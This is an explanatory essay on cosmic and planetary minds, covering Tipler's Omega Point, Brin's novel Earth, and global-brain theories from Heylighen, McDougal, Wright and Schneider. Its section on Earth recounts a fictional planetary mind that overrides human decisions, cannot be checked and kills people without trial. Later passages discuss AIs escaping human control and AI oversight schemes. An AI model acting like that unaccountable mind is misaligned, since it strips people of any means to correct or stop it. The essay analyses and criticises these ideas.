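In 1994 Tipler admitted that he didn't yet believe in the Omega Point, because the theory's beauty was the only point in its favor. Deutsch was more confident. He argued from what he calls the Turing principle, which says that a universal computer, able to simulate any physical environment to any accuracy, is physically possible. Such a computer needs unlimited steps and memory. As far as he could see, only a universe that ends in an Omega Point provides them, so he inferred that our universe will end that way. He thought the theory should prevail until somebody refuted it.

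That is a lot to infer from computers on Earth, all of which have run for a finite number of steps. Deutsch answers that an approximate Turing principle would explain nothing. But every actual computer would work just as it does now in a universe with a huge, finite limit on computing, so we can't infer from their success which sort of universe we live in.

In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), the philosopher Clément Vidal concludes that this refutes the core assumption of Tipler's theory. Some of Tipler's other predictions have also failed. He expected a Hubble constant, the present rate of expansion, of at most 45 kilometres per second per megaparsec, but the measured values are around 70. He predicted a mass of about 220 GeV for the Higgs boson, which turned out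 to be 125 GeV. His range for the top quark, 165 to 205 GeV, does include the measured 173. He derived the particle masses from a specific proposal about how life would transfer its information out of matter, so the Higgs result damages that proposal more than the basic idea and is a smaller problem than the acceleration.

Tipler accepts part of this. In a 2024 interview with the science writer John Horgan, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, he said the worst mistake of his life was placing a period of acceleration in the universe's contracting phase instead of its expanding one. He still expects a collapse, and now claims to derive it from known laws. He argues that black holes slowly evaporate, and that if one evaporated completely it would destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids, so the universe must end before any black hole finishes evaporating. The second law of thermodynamics,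 he says, then rules out horizons at the end. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography*, Tipler adds that a collapse without horizons has essentially no chance of happening unaided, and concludes that intelligent life must almost certainly be there to guide it.

The first step is the weak one. Many physicists think that the information escapes in the radiation a black hole gives off. If so, black holes can evaporate completely and the universe need not end. The argument concludes that the laws of physics guarantee the survival of intelligent life, and even someone who accepted every step could reasonably take that as a sign that a premise is wrong. The physicist Lawrence Krauss (2007), in *More dangerous than nonsense*, a review of Tipler's next book, wrote that the universe doesn't have to recollapse and that all the evidence so far suggests it won't.

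More recent measurements have reopened the question slightly. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, has been weakening. When the team combined its map with data on the cosmic background radiation and exploding stars, a changing dark energy fitted better than a constant one by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the catalogue of exploding stars. Physicists usually want five before announcing a discovery.

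Even if the signal is real and dark energy is weakening, the expansion need not reverse. If dark energy faded to nothing, a flat universe would keep expanding for ever, but more and more slowly. For a recollapse, dark energy would have to become negative and start pulling things together, or the universe would have to be closed, with enough matter to halt the expansion once dark energy had faded. DESI measures how the universe expanded in the past and can't show that either condition will be met. Its results make recollapse harder to rule out than it would be if dark energy were constant, but they don't make it likely. Even a recollapse would satisfy only one of Tipler's four assumptions.

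#### Thinking slowly for ever

Tipler told Horgan that his theory began as a response to *Time without end*, in which the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) asked how life might survive in a universe that never stops expanding. Dyson proposed that life could slow down as space cools, because a thought takes less energy at a lower temperature. If the temperature and life's energy use both halve from one era to the next, life has the same number of thoughts in every era, for ever, but its total energy use never exceeds twice what it used in the first era. *Universe creation on a computer* explains, following Barrow and Tipler, that the total energy can be finite while energy divided by temperature adds up to infinity.

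Dyson's conclusion depends on life being able to adapt to any temperature, however low. Vidal reports that Krauss and Glenn Starkman objected in 2000 that advanced thought must sometimes erase information, that erasing it uses energy, and that no finite system can perform infinitely many such computations on a finite supply. A constant dark energy strengthens the objection because it stops the temperature of space from falling to zero. Dyson's proposal fits the observed expansion much better than Tipler's does, but it probably doesn't provide eternal life either.

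### From unlimited computing to reviving the dead

Tipler's best-known claim is that the Omega Point will resurrect everyone who has ever lived, as simulations in the computers of the far future. This would require more than unlimited computing. Minds would have to be programs, so that running the right program would bring a person back. The computers would also need to have the right programs, and whoever controls them would have to want to run them.

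Tipler defines a person as a program that can pass the Turing test. Future beings might find the right programs by recovering traces of the past from ancient light, but he also has a fallback that needs no records. By the Bekenstein bound, about 3 × 10⁴⁵ bits are enough to describe a human body completely. The number of possible human beings, counting every distinct quantum state, is therefore finite, though it has around 10⁴⁵ digits. A large enough computer could run them all, including everyone who has died. The number of possible versions of the visible universe has about 10¹²³ digits. Since memory grows roughly in inverse proportion to the time left, this would all happen just before the end. *The Tiplerian Scenario* gives Tipler's range as between 10^(−10¹⁰) and 10^(−10¹²³) seconds before it.

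Simulating every possible person would also produce vast numbers of people who never lived, and copies of real people with false memories. Nothing in the computer would distinguish the people who had actually lived from the rest. Tipler accepts the extra people because he holds the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, in which every possible person exists somewhere anyway. Oppy argues that a simulation only represents a person, and that one produced without any causal link to the dead wouldn't bring them back even if the physics were correct. Uploading also raises the question of whether a copy can ever be the same person, which better physics won't settle.

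Even if the Omega Point could resurrect us, it might not choose to. In 1989 Tipler wrote that he could not say whether it would, though he thought a drive for total knowledge seemed to require it. By 1994 he was arguing that it would resurrect us. Deutsch accepts that the technology would allow it, but regards the rest as informed speculation. He imagines a medieval master builder who foresees modern engineering perfectly. The builder would confidently predict cathedrals a mile high, and he would be wrong, because the people who could build them wanted other things. Tipler replies that such a building is still too expensive and that somebody will put one up eventually. He may be right about the building, but minds at the end of the universe are probably harder to predict than people a few centuries away.

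Tipler is willing to rely on the guess. When Horgan asked him whether AI might destroy humanity, he said he wasn't worried, because superhuman machines would know that they could resurrect us and would think of destroying us as "putting us on ice".

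## How does the planetary mind in Brin's Earth work?

The planetary mind in David Brin's novel *Earth* wakes up in about 2038, whereas Tipler's Omega Point would come at the end of the universe. It lets the ten billion people then alive go on arguing about it. In an afterword in *Tierra*, the Spanish edition, Brin (1990) rejects the usual choice between stubborn individualism and absorption into a uniform whole as too simple. He calls the novel a thought experiment about one possible future, not a prediction.

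### How the mind comes about

Nearly everyone in the story uses the Net, a worldwide data network. The physicist Alex Lustig has lost a microscopic black hole inside the Earth. While searching for it, his team finds a larger one, Beta, which seems to be alien and is eating the planet. To move Beta, they build "gazers", which work like lasers but emit gravity instead of light. A machine at the surface sends a pulse of gravitational waves downwards. The pulse picks up energy from electric currents at the boundary between the rocky mantle and the molten core, bounces off Beta and comes out as a powerful beam. Each shot also changes the currents. After months of firing, the boundary holds an intricate web of superconducting channels, which carry current without resistance and can store patterns.

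Jen Wolling, a Nobel-winning biologist and Lustig's grandmother, has been working on a new model of consciousness. When rival groups start fighting each other with gazers, she runs one deep in an African gold mine. An attack fatally injures her, but by then the channels contain a pattern modelled on a human mind.

Daisy McClennon, an environmental extremist and brilliant hacker, then takes over several gazers and tunes them to kill people while sparing most other animals. She wants to cut humanity from ten billion to about ten thousand. Lustig, fighting her almost alone, cries out for help, and his equipment turns the words into gravitational waves. These connect the channels below to the Net above, and the world's data pours in. Much of it is contradictory, so something has to arbitrate, and two programs compete to do it. Daisy's appears on the world's screens as a dragon, and Jen's appears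 as a tiger. The tiger wins after the Mississippi breaks through its dams and destroys Daisy's house and the cables she depends on.

The plot summary in *Earth by David Brin* (Cercone, 2019) treats the result as Jen's own mind transferred into the planet, which would make it something like an upload. The novel is less definite. The new mind describes itself as the sum of many parts, and "Jen" is the self it adopts when it has to think on a human scale. It notices that it is judging Jen's suitability for this role by Jen's own standards. A technician who sees her face on a screen feels that it both is and isn't the woman whose body lies behind him. So the planetary mind starts from one person, but most of what it thinks with comes from everyone else.

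### What would be left without the gazers?

Brin says in the afterword that he invented the special kind of black hole and that readers may dismiss the science of making them. He is a little bolder in *Macro-Consciousness*, an essay from October 2025, where he recalls his speculation about superconducting minerals deep in the mantle and adds, half joking, that nobody has disproved it (Brin, 2025). But the base of the mantle is at several thousand degrees, and no confirmed superconductor works anywhere near that temperature. Even if one did, much more would be needed to make a mind.

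Brin's claim that individuality and a planetary mind are compatible could be true outside the story. The novel supports it with Jen's theory of ordinary minds. She thinks each person contains many competing part-selves. In her view, if one of them ruled the others as a queen rules a termite colony, the mind might be powerful, but it would be rigid and insane. She thinks the happiest and sanest people try to keep their promises but can tolerate some inconsistency in themselves.

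Her student Nelson applies this to the planet. He decides that people's quarrels are part of the new mind's thinking, much as a person's inner arguments are part of that person's thinking. If so, a planet on which everyone thought alike would have less of a mind. This answers both of Brin's complaints about the standard version of Teilhard, since people remain individuals and the whole has billions of thoughts at once.

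The theory doesn't explain how quarrels could combine to form a mind, though. An election combines millions of conflicting opinions into one result, but few people would conclude that an electorate has experiences. In the novel, the Net never becomes conscious by itself. Near the end, Daisy realises that it is only one limb of something much larger, which still lacks a consciousness to guide it. The channels that join everything together belong to the novel's invented physics, so anyone who wants to defend Brin's model as a real possibility needs to find something else that could join the parts.

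Some reviewers noticed a gap here too, although they were judging the book as a story. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Earth* (2014) complains that the late twists "seem to come from nowhere" and calls Jen "literally a deus ex machina", though it concedes that the twists make some sense. Kirkus Reviews (1990) found the plot increasingly unlikely, and a reader on Fable, a site for discussing books, felt that the science fiction had suddenly turned into fantasy. Publishers Weekly's *Earth* (1990), however, called the novel "outstandingly satisfying".

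The complaint is only partly fair. The young planet already seems to say "I am" on the opening pages, some chapters are headed "Noosphere", and Jen's ideas about consciousness prepare the reader for the kind of mind that appears. But the step from a pattern in the currents to a being that is aware and can choose takes only a few pages, and Brin mostly asserts that it happens.

### What can each level know, and who can overrule whom?

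The Net and the channels link the two levels. Traffic on the Net belongs to the planetary mind's inner life, somewhat as silent speech belongs to a person's. The mind also feels the electrical activity of living things, and it can produce evidence of what particular people have done in secret. The novel doesn't establish whether it can read a thought that someone has never put into words.

People know much less about the mind. They can question it on special channels, where it often answers with another question. When they ask what it is, it replies that it is open to suggestions. Some think it is an independent being with its own plan, and others think it is only a new kind of consensus. Nelson wonders whether a thought would worry about losing its independence if it learned that it was part of something bigger, and guesses that some would and some wouldn't. His comparison is imperfect because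 people, unlike thoughts, have lives of their own to lose. Whether people could also be parts of a conscious whole is a philosophical question that the story can't answer.

The planetary mind leaves most decisions to governments, international bodies and private organisations. It reserves a few for itself:

- All existing mines in the Earth's crust must close within a generation, and nobody may open new ones. Industry will have to get its metals from space.
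- Certain forests need immediate protection, and some of the most harmful industries have to stop.
- The refugees who live on a floating nation of barges must leave, because the oceans are too delicate for it.
- Anyone may build a gazer, but the mind supplies the energy and can refuse a request.

It can also intervene in individual cases, as when it orders military interrogators to release a man. After the war, it kills at most a hundred people without trial. They die suddenly, in the same way as Daisy's victims, and evidence appears on journalists' screens that they were among the worst polluters, conspirators and liars. The mind comments that death is still part of the process.

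People can't overrule any of this. They can criticise the mind and even plot against it openly on the Net, but only because the plots can't succeed. The shuttle pilot Teresa Tikhana is surprised at how little she wants to rebel. She considers several reasons, including that the mind isn't interested in running private lives and that rebellion would be useless.

### Weak and strong Gaia

Brin based his living planet on the Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s. He distinguishes weak Gaia, in which the biosphere works as a single self-regulating organism, from strong Gaia, in which the planet has a mind and can act on purpose. In the 2025 essay, he says strong Gaia never had much credence. Many scientists accept that living things affect the climate and the chemistry of the air, sometimes in ways that keep conditions steady,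 but they would consider even the claim that the planet is literally an organism a strong one.

A system can regulate itself without a mind. Lovelock illustrated this with an imaginary planet covered in dark and pale daisies. When the planet is cold, the dark daisies do better because they absorb more sunlight, and as they spread they warm their surroundings. When it is hot, the pale ones do better, and they cool the planet by reflecting light. The temperature stays within a range that suits daisies, although the daisies have no such goal. *Earth* (Brin, 1990) gives prominence to a similar claim, that self-awareness is "probably overrated" and that a complex system can regulate itself successfully without it.

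The biologist Richard Dawkins objected to treating the planet as an organism. Natural selection produces well-regulated animals because badly regulated ones leave fewer offspring, but the Earth has no competitors and no offspring. Brin hints at an answer at the end of the novel, when a sealed ark full of African wildlife settles on the Moon and Nelson thinks of it as the mother planet's first child. But offspring produced after 2038 couldn't explain how the Earth became well regulated before then.

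The novel uses weak Gaia as its background, since people in 2038 have badly damaged the systems that keep the planet habitable. Strong Gaia becomes true only in the last chapters, and only because people built the Net and the gazers. Members of a Gaian church insist that the Earth was always conscious, others credit technology, and Nelson thinks each side is both right and wrong. The plot better supports those who credit technology. Because people make the planet conscious in this story, scientific support for weak Gaia would not make Brin's planetary mind any more likely.

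Brin was also wary of the popular idea that human beings are already the planet's brain. In *Gaia, Freedom, and Human Nature*, a 1992 speech to librarians, he asked what sort of brain gives its own body cancer. In a 2009 blog post, *Brin#2 Thoughts on the Singularity*, he suggested that Gaia would do well to have more than one caretaker species as its "frontal lobes". He had in mind dolphins and chimpanzees that people had raised to human-level intelligence, who might notice mistakes that people miss.

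### Clarke's Overmind and Asimov's Galaxia

Brin thinks that science-fiction writers of the 1950s and 1960s turned to group minds out of despair. They feared that quarrelsome individuals with nuclear weapons would destroy themselves, and some kind of overmind seemed the only way to prevent this.

In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), the last generation of human children develops psychic powers. The children stop being separate persons and join the Overmind, a vast being that has already absorbed many other species, and they destroy the Earth as they leave. Their parents can't go with them and have no say. Clarke presents this absorption as both a triumph and a catastrophe.

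Isaac Asimov describes a gentler version of the planetary mind in *Foundation's Edge* (1982). Gaia is a planet on which people, animals, plants and rocks share a single consciousness. Its people keep their names and personalities but share memories and a common will. Galaxia would extend this arrangement to the whole galaxy. One man, Golan Trevize, chooses it on everybody's behalf and spends the next book trying to work out why. He eventually learns that Daneel Olivaw, a robot many thousands of years old, has been steering humanity towards it.

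According to Brin, Asimov became increasingly uncomfortable with Galaxia. Brin took up this discomfort in *Foundation's Triumph* (1999), a sequel he wrote after Asimov's death. In it, the aged mathematician Hari Seldon learns of Daneel's plan and doubts it. His doubts are reasonable, because Daneel is a robot whose deepest rule is to protect humanity, and he has an obvious motive to turn it into a single, well-behaved being that is easier to protect.

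*Earth* protects individuality better than Clarke's or Asimov's version of a shared mind. Clarke's children lose their individuality altogether. Asimov's Gaians keep their personalities, but they feel what the whole wants, so it's hard to see how they could disagree with it for long. In *Earth*, people keep their own wishes and can loathe the planetary mind all their lives.

The people in Brin's *Earth* don't consent to their planetary mind. They find out about it only once it exists, and although they can object, they still have to live under its rules. Clarke's children never choose either, and Trevize chooses for everybody else. Teilhard's model does better on consent, because he allowed that part of humanity might refuse Omega.

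### One mind at the top

Brin's planetary mind is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that may still allow a great deal of freedom lower down. It controls an overwhelming source of energy, nobody can attack its hardware in the Earth's interior, and its decisions are final when it chooses to make them. In the novel, individuality coexists with planetary unity, but Brin doesn't show that either can coexist with checks on whoever speaks for the whole.

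The way the mind begins makes this more worrying. Daisy sees that the first person to install a program in the channels will take everything, and she nearly does. If the river had broken through an hour later, the same process might have produced a planetary mind that wanted to leave one human being in a million alive. Nothing about the technology favoured Jen, so the good ending depends on her character, the flood and possibly some help from Pedro Manella, a journalist who may be an alien.

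A defender could reply that Jen's model of consciousness is thoroughly plural, so a mind that grew from it would have its own reasons to protect diversity. The text partly supports this. When contradictions pile up, the new mind is tempted to reduce and simplify, but it holds back because it expects to need variety later. It also does some of its thinking with human minds, so destroying people would damage it. But Daisy had realised that the channels could run without cables, satellites or engineers, so the mind's survival doesn't depend on humanity. Its restraint will last only as long as its judgement stays good. Manella, at least, is willing to imagine people as the planet's white blood cells, who might have to sacrifice themselves for it.

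Brin's 1992 speech to librarians contains a good argument against trusting the planetary mind. He said that leaders throughout history have suppressed criticism because it makes their lives harder, and that criticism is "the only known antidote to error". He compared free speech to an immune system that hunts down bad ideas. The planetary mind tolerates criticism better than most rulers do, but it also hunts down people. If it picks the wrong hundred, nobody can correct the mistake or make it stop.

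### From a planetary mind to rival AIs

When Brin writes about real AI, he doesn't want a single entity at the top, unlike in the novel. Brin (2026) argues that people have only tamed powerful predators by setting them against each other, as lawyers, businesses and scientists compete, and that AIs could hold each other accountable in the same way. He is doubtful about kill switches, state regulation and attempts to teach machines ethics, though he grants that some of these ideas have merit.

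Brin was considering the idea as early as 1992, when he asked whether everyone who spoke up on the Net should have a public credibility rating, and worried that this might become a tyranny of the majority. He also rejected Asimov's built-in laws of robotics because he thought clever machines would become lawyers and interpret the laws to suit themselves. He preferred the idea of raising AIs as children, as members of our civilisation.

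In a 2023 article for *Wired*, Brin made a more specific proposal: each powerful AI would have a registered identity, tied to a particular piece of hardware, and would build up a reputation under that name. People and other AIs could then refuse to deal with unregistered AIs, and AIs could earn rewards for exposing rivals that misbehave. Without a fixed identity, an AI could escape a bad reputation by copying itself or changing its name.

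Brin continues the argument in his 2026 book, *AiLIEN MINDS*. He says the tools for a soft landing already exist in the ways citizens deal with each other and bring up children, and the last full chapter is about "disputation". In *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt adapted from the book for Metro Silicon Valley, he explains why he doesn't expect a general pause in AI research to work. Genetic engineers managed one in 1975, but they were few, mature and known to each other, and he thinks none of that is true of AI developers. He also warns that a caste of AI masters might reduce people to useful drones in something like a termite hive. Jen Wolling used the termite image in *Earth* for a mind with a tyrant on top, so Brin's fear has stayed much the same since 1990, though his remedy has changed.

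Competition also appears in both *Earth* and Brin's proposal for AI, but in different roles. In the novel, people compete and argue inside the planetary mind, which has no rival and remarks that it seems to be the only one of its kind. In the proposal, the most powerful minds must themselves face rivals. A being that nobody can expose, punish or replace would not meet this requirement, however pleasant it was. Rivalry among AIs therefore replaces the planetary mind as a way of keeping greater minds safe. Such rivalry could support only a much weaker version of the planetary mind, in which people and AIs argue their way to a worldwide consensus that has no power to enforce itself. Teresa considers this reading of the new mind, but it is hard to reconcile with the hundred deaths.

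Brin's proposal could fail if rival AIs gain more by colluding than by informing on each other, or if one pulls so far ahead that it has little to fear from the rest. Human rivals also compete under enforced rules. Lawyers, for example, argue before a judge, and the state can use force to uphold the verdict. Competition has restrained powerful people only with this kind of enforcement, so rival AIs would probably need an arbiter too. Democracies try to keep the state itself in check by letting citizens dismiss the people who run it. The citizens of *Earth* have no way to dismiss their arbiter, which is far more powerful than any state.

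## Could a worldwide network become a mind without anyone designing it?

In *Earth*, Brin uses invented physics to turn the Net into a mind. Supporters of the global brain hypothesis think a real network might become one without it. They hold that people and machines linked by worldwide networks are becoming one information-processing system comparable to a brain. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, has developed the idea in the most detail. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) describes a network that makes decisions, solves problems and discovers new ideas without any person, organisation or machine controlling it.

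### Coordination without a centre

The nodes of this network are people, computers and stores of knowledge. They coordinate partly through *stigmergy*, in which one individual's action leaves a trace in a shared place and the trace prompts someone else to act. Heylighen's favourite example is Wikipedia. Someone writes two weak paragraphs about a village church, a stranger corrects a date, and a third person adds a photograph. Nobody assigns these jobs, and the three never need to meet. As the article grows, it gives later visitors more to correct or extend.

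Markets can even be goal-directed without anyone in charge. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) compares them to the control systems that keep a body at a steady temperature. If wheat runs short, its price rises, farmers grow more and the shortage shrinks, though no farmer or shopper is trying to balance supply and demand. This is good evidence that a large system can regulate itself without a planner. But Heylighen concedes that markets also produce speculative bubbles and leave pollution unchecked, and that a government has to correct these faults from outside, so even his best example needs some central control.

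### A network that learns

On the early web, authors put in every link by hand. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen wanted links to change with use, much as connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active in quick succession. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, gave each link a weight and used three rules to adjust it:

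- When a reader follows a link from A to B, add 1 to that link.
- When a reader goes from A to B and then to C, add 0.5 to the direct link from A to C.
- When a reader follows a link from A to B, add 0.3 to the link from B back to A.

Suppose a cookery site has pages on bread, yeast, beer and sourdough. All the link weights start near zero, and each page displays only its two strongest links. The bread page happens to begin with links to yeast and beer. Of twelve readers who start there, ten click on yeast and two on beer. Six of the ten then go on to sourdough. The link from bread to yeast now has a weight of 10, and the link from bread to beer has a weight of 2. The link from bread to sourdough has a weight of 3, because each of the six readers who took the two-step route added 0.5. Although no reader has gone straight from bread to sourdough, sourdough therefore replaces beer on the bread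 page, and later readers can reach it in one click instead of two.

Bollen and Heylighen tried this with the 150 most common English nouns. Volunteers saw a noun with ten others listed below it, and picked the one they associated with it most strongly. That took them to the chosen noun's page, where they picked again. Bollen and Heylighen ran the experiment twice in 1995, with about 600 people each time. In the second run, the list under "mind" was random at first, with "table", "order" and "figure" at the top. After 4,200 choices across the network, "thought", "idea" and "knowledge" were at the top. The nouns had also formed sensible groups, such as words for time.

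As a side effect, popular words attracted more visitors, so their links improved while those of neglected words stayed poor. In the first run, almost every path ended up in the same cluster. The rule about return links, which Bollen and Heylighen added for the second run, reduced the problem.

*A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models* reports a correlation of 0.58 between the two final networks. That is fairly high given that the runs had different random starting points and slightly different rules. Bollen and Heylighen also had a program with known associations browse 20 new networks. The resulting structures had an average correlation of 0.82 with the program's associations, so the method can recover the associations its users hold.

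Such a network learns which things people connect, but it still lacks most of what would make it a mind. It has no goals of its own. On the cookery site, the only goals were the readers', and if they had liked a page with a dangerous recipe, the rules would have promoted it just as readily. The network also has no model of itself, so it can't detect that its links are misleading. It doesn't act as a unit either, because each weight changes separately and nothing uses all of them together.

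Bollen and Heylighen saw part of this problem. They wrote that brains use knowledge to guide behaviour and then correct it according to the results, whereas the web of 1996 only stored information. Their rules let a network learn but didn't give it any behaviour for that learning to guide. Heylighen later called choosing a sequence of actions the hardest function to automate on the web. He suggested a shopping program that finds the best price and then places the order. AI agents can now do tasks like that, but each task is done for a particular customer, and a million separate tasks don't amount to a decision by the network.

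### Turchin's metasystem transition

Heylighen's account of how a collection of parts could start to act as one comes from Valentin Turchin, a computer scientist and Soviet dissident. Turchin called the change a *metasystem transition*, in which separate systems become integrated and a new level of control over them emerges. The website of Principia Cybernetica, a project that Turchin and Heylighen helped to found, gives the formula "control of A = A′", where A is the highest activity the systems already carry out and A′ is the new activity of controlling it.

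The standard example is the origin of animals. A free-living cell feeds and divides independently. In an animal, signals from other cells help determine when a cell divides and whether it becomes muscle or nerve. If A is cell division, A′ is the body's control of cell division. Some living things are in between, such as *Volvox*, an alga whose colonies are up to a millimetre across and each descend from a single cell.

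Turchin predicted that people would go through a similar transition and form a global "superbeing" by connecting their nervous systems directly. Heylighen, the hypothesis's leading advocate, treats it as a forecast about where the network is heading. He wrote in 2011 that humanity could not yet count as a superorganism, and he compares present society to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can survive either together or apart.

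### McDougal's planetary brain

Two recent books give AI a much larger part in the network. In *Could a planet really develop a brain?*, an excerpt from *Gaia Wakes* (2025), the development economist Topher McDougal sets out his "Gaiacephalos hypothesis": Earth could grow a single consciousness out of computers, cables and the companies and governments that run them. People would design the first parts, but not the whole. McDougal says this could happen but declines to call it probable.

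McDougal argues that life has already moved up in scale four times, with simple cells, complex cells, animals with brains and centralised states. Each time, successful units preyed on others until prey became scarce. Cooperation then became more advantageous, and units joined into collectives. These were hard to manage, so the ones that developed a centre for processing information did best. He sees environmental destruction and the growth of a planetary brain as two halves of a fifth round. His planetary brain has a coordinating centre, so it resembles an animal's brain much more than Heylighen's network does.

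People would keep supporting roles under a higher intelligence. The podcast notes *Is Planet Earth Waking Up?* compare people to organelles, the working parts of a cell, that would translate between AI networks and the living world. For example, a farmer might tell the system that the soil is dry and then carry out its instructions. It's not clear why the system would still need farmers, since sensors and robots could do the same work. McDougal himself asks whether we will have "worked ourselves out of a job". A reviewer for the Morning Star adds that such a brain might be no more accountable than the economy it replaced.

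### Wright's noosphere with AIs in it

The journalist Robert Wright's *The God Test* (2026) starts from Teilhard's noosphere. Teilhard expected computers to help people think, but Wright expects AIs to be neurons of the global brain alongside people. Wright thinks an AI trained on a vast amount of human writing is already a kind of brain made of brains, so a noosphere full of AIs would be a "brain of brains of brains" (quoted in Undark's *Book Review*, 2026).

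Wright explains the growth of this brain in material terms, without an Omega drawing it forward, using an argument from his earlier book *Nonzero*. According to Scialabba (2026), Wright holds that evolution increases complexity, and that complexity favours strategies from which both sides gain. Writing, money and law each allowed more people to cooperate in this way, and AI is the next such technology. Wright remains open to the idea that the process has a purpose, possibly one that comes from natural selection among universes. But his explanation does not require a purpose, so it gives no reason to believe in one.

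The idea that AIs are collective minds is somewhat plausible. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, an essay for his newsletter, Wright suggests that ChatGPT answers a historical question roughly as its sources would if they all met and voted. But companies adjust their models after the first stage of training, so the answers also reflect the companies' choices. The comparison is also only about what a single AI contains, so it doesn't show that a network of AIs and people would itself be a mind.

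AIs can pursue goals and act, which gives the network some of what the 150 nouns lacked. But these are abilities of the individual nodes. People could always pursue goals too, and eight billion of them exchanging messages have not yet become one agent. Wright also warns that the network might lead to a worldwide authoritarian state under human or AI control, according to the review *The God Test* (2026) in Publishers Weekly.

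### Do enough connections make an agent?

Two early supporters of the global brain, the physicist Peter Russell, who coined the phrase in 1982, and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress, pointed out that a brain has about 10 billion neurons and that the Earth would soon have about 10 billion people. They suggested that a new level of organisation might appear at around that size. Heylighen dismisses this as a "coarse analogy", and adds that the usual estimate for the brain is now nearer 100 billion neurons. Even a perfect match would prove little, because a telephone system with as many connections as a brain would still do nothing until somebody made a call.

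A better argument draws on the global workspace theory of consciousness. On this theory, the brain has many specialised parts that work mostly on their own, and conscious thought occurs in a shared space where they can all use the same information. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen argues that the web is such a space for people. One difficulty is that a brain's workspace gets the parts to work on the same problem by holding only a few things at a time. The web holds billions of things, and different people look at different ones, so it doesn't focus them on a common problem in the same way.

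#### An attempt to measure it

Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, went beyond analogy. They borrowed a quantity called φ (phi), which neuroscientists had developed as a measure of consciousness. It captures how much better you can account for a system's behaviour by looking at the whole than by looking at the parts separately:

φ = (uncertainty left by the parts, added up) − (uncertainty left by the whole)

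Suppose two machines each start at random on heads or tails and then swap states. You can't predict either machine's next state from its own first state, so each leaves one bit of uncertainty, or two bits in total. If you know both first states, you can predict both next states with no uncertainty. φ is the difference, 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If each machine repeated its own state instead, φ would be zero.

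Engel and Malone first tested whether groups with higher φ work better together. For 68 groups of four people, they calculated φ from who spoke or typed when, and found that it had a correlation of 0.37 with how well the group did on a range of tasks. Among groups of Wikipedia editors, φ was higher for better articles, but the relationship was weak. Once Engel and Malone allowed for the number of editors and edits, φ no longer differed reliably between the groups behind the best class of articles and those behind the lowest.

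They then analyzed internet traffic from one major trunk line over six years. They took one-minute samples about six months apart and recorded which machines sent data in each tenth of a second. After adjusting for a change in the recording equipment, they found that φ rose over the period. They compared the same number of machines each time, so the growth of the internet can't explain the rise.

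This is evidence that the traffic was becoming more interdependent. But the study recorded when machines sent data, not what the data was for, and two machines that swap heads and tails also have a positive φ. Engel and Malone say their results don't prove that groups can be conscious. They also didn't measure whether the network pursues goals of its own, which matters most here, and the only evidence that a global brain does so is analogy.

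### One planet and no competitors

Dawkins's objection to Gaia, that the Earth has no competitors or offspring, also applies to a global brain. Natural selection had enormous numbers of organisms to work on when cells first joined into animals, and the transition was still difficult. Principia Cybernetica cites the biologist Leo Buss's count of 23 groups of mostly single-celled organisms. Seventeen produced multicellular forms, but only three (plants, fungi and animals) developed specialised cells in more than a handful of species.

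The Earth's worldwide network has no rivals, so selection among planets gives no reason to expect the network to come to serve the whole. McDougal's precedents of cells, animals and states don't help, because they all had rivals of their own kind. Turchin's theory has the same difficulty, because it relies on natural selection to create each new level of control.

Heylighen replies that a system can be alive without reproducing, as a childless aunt is. In his view, what counts is that a system produces its own parts, as society does when people and factories make more people and factories. He adds that the Earth might one day have offspring, as colonies on other planets. This may answer whether society is alive. But the aunt inherited her well-organised body from a long line of ancestors who did reproduce, and the global network has no such ancestors.

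His better reply is that selection also works on groups *within* the planet. Groups whose customs promote cooperation tend to outcompete groups whose customs don't. Heylighen also cites the evolutionist John Stewart, who imagines a warlord seizing a community to exploit it. To hold off rival warlords, he has to make the community thrive, so he ends up protecting it from cheats. This plausibly explains how societies grew from bands to nations. But it depends on rivals, and a network that included everybody would have none, so the pressure that produced cooperation would fade just as the global brain was complete.

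Smaller things inside the network, such as firms, ideas and links, would still compete. Selection among them could make the network more useful, as it did with the nouns. But it favours whatever customers and readers choose, which need not make the network better at acting as a whole. This removes the main reason to expect a planetary mind to arise without a designer, though it doesn't show that one is impossible. People might still build one on purpose, but that would be a different model.

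### Opposed interests

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so a skin cell loses nothing by dying for the whole. People are not related in this way, and they often do better by taking the benefits of a group and leaving the work to others. Heylighen notes that earlier global brain theorists had not tackled this free-rider problem. He and the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed conformity as the solution. In a group whose members communicate closely, the majority puts pressure on anyone who breaks its rules, and a lone cheat finds this hard to resist. Cooperation should therefore spread as communication does.

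Heylighen wants a global brain that increases freedom and diversity, because a system needs many different responses to cope with many different problems. Pressure to conform works against this, since it falls on a lone dissident as much as on a lone cheat. A society could be strict about cheating and relaxed about everything else, but conformity alone wouldn't ensure that, because it can enforce bad rules as well as good ones. Something else would have to protect the dissidents.

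Heylighen also points out that people who share information still have it, and often gain reputation or useful corrections in return. That is true of encyclopedia articles, but military plans and trade secrets lose much of their value once rivals know them.

Countries might refuse to join. Heylighen thinks few will, because isolated countries such as North Korea lose trade, knowledge and new technology. He considers rival blocs, each a separate superorganism, possible but unlikely. He may be right that most countries will stay connected, but they can still be enemies and use the same network to spy on each other.

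The philosopher Susan Schneider's version of the hypothesis allows for this division. Schneider argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) that companies are joining their AI services into worldwide "megasystems", and that people become nodes in these systems when they exchange information with them. A company might keep control of its global brain, which Schneider calls "leashed in", or the system might develop its own goals and become autonomous. In January 2025 Schneider expected at least one global brain within five to ten years, if none existed already.

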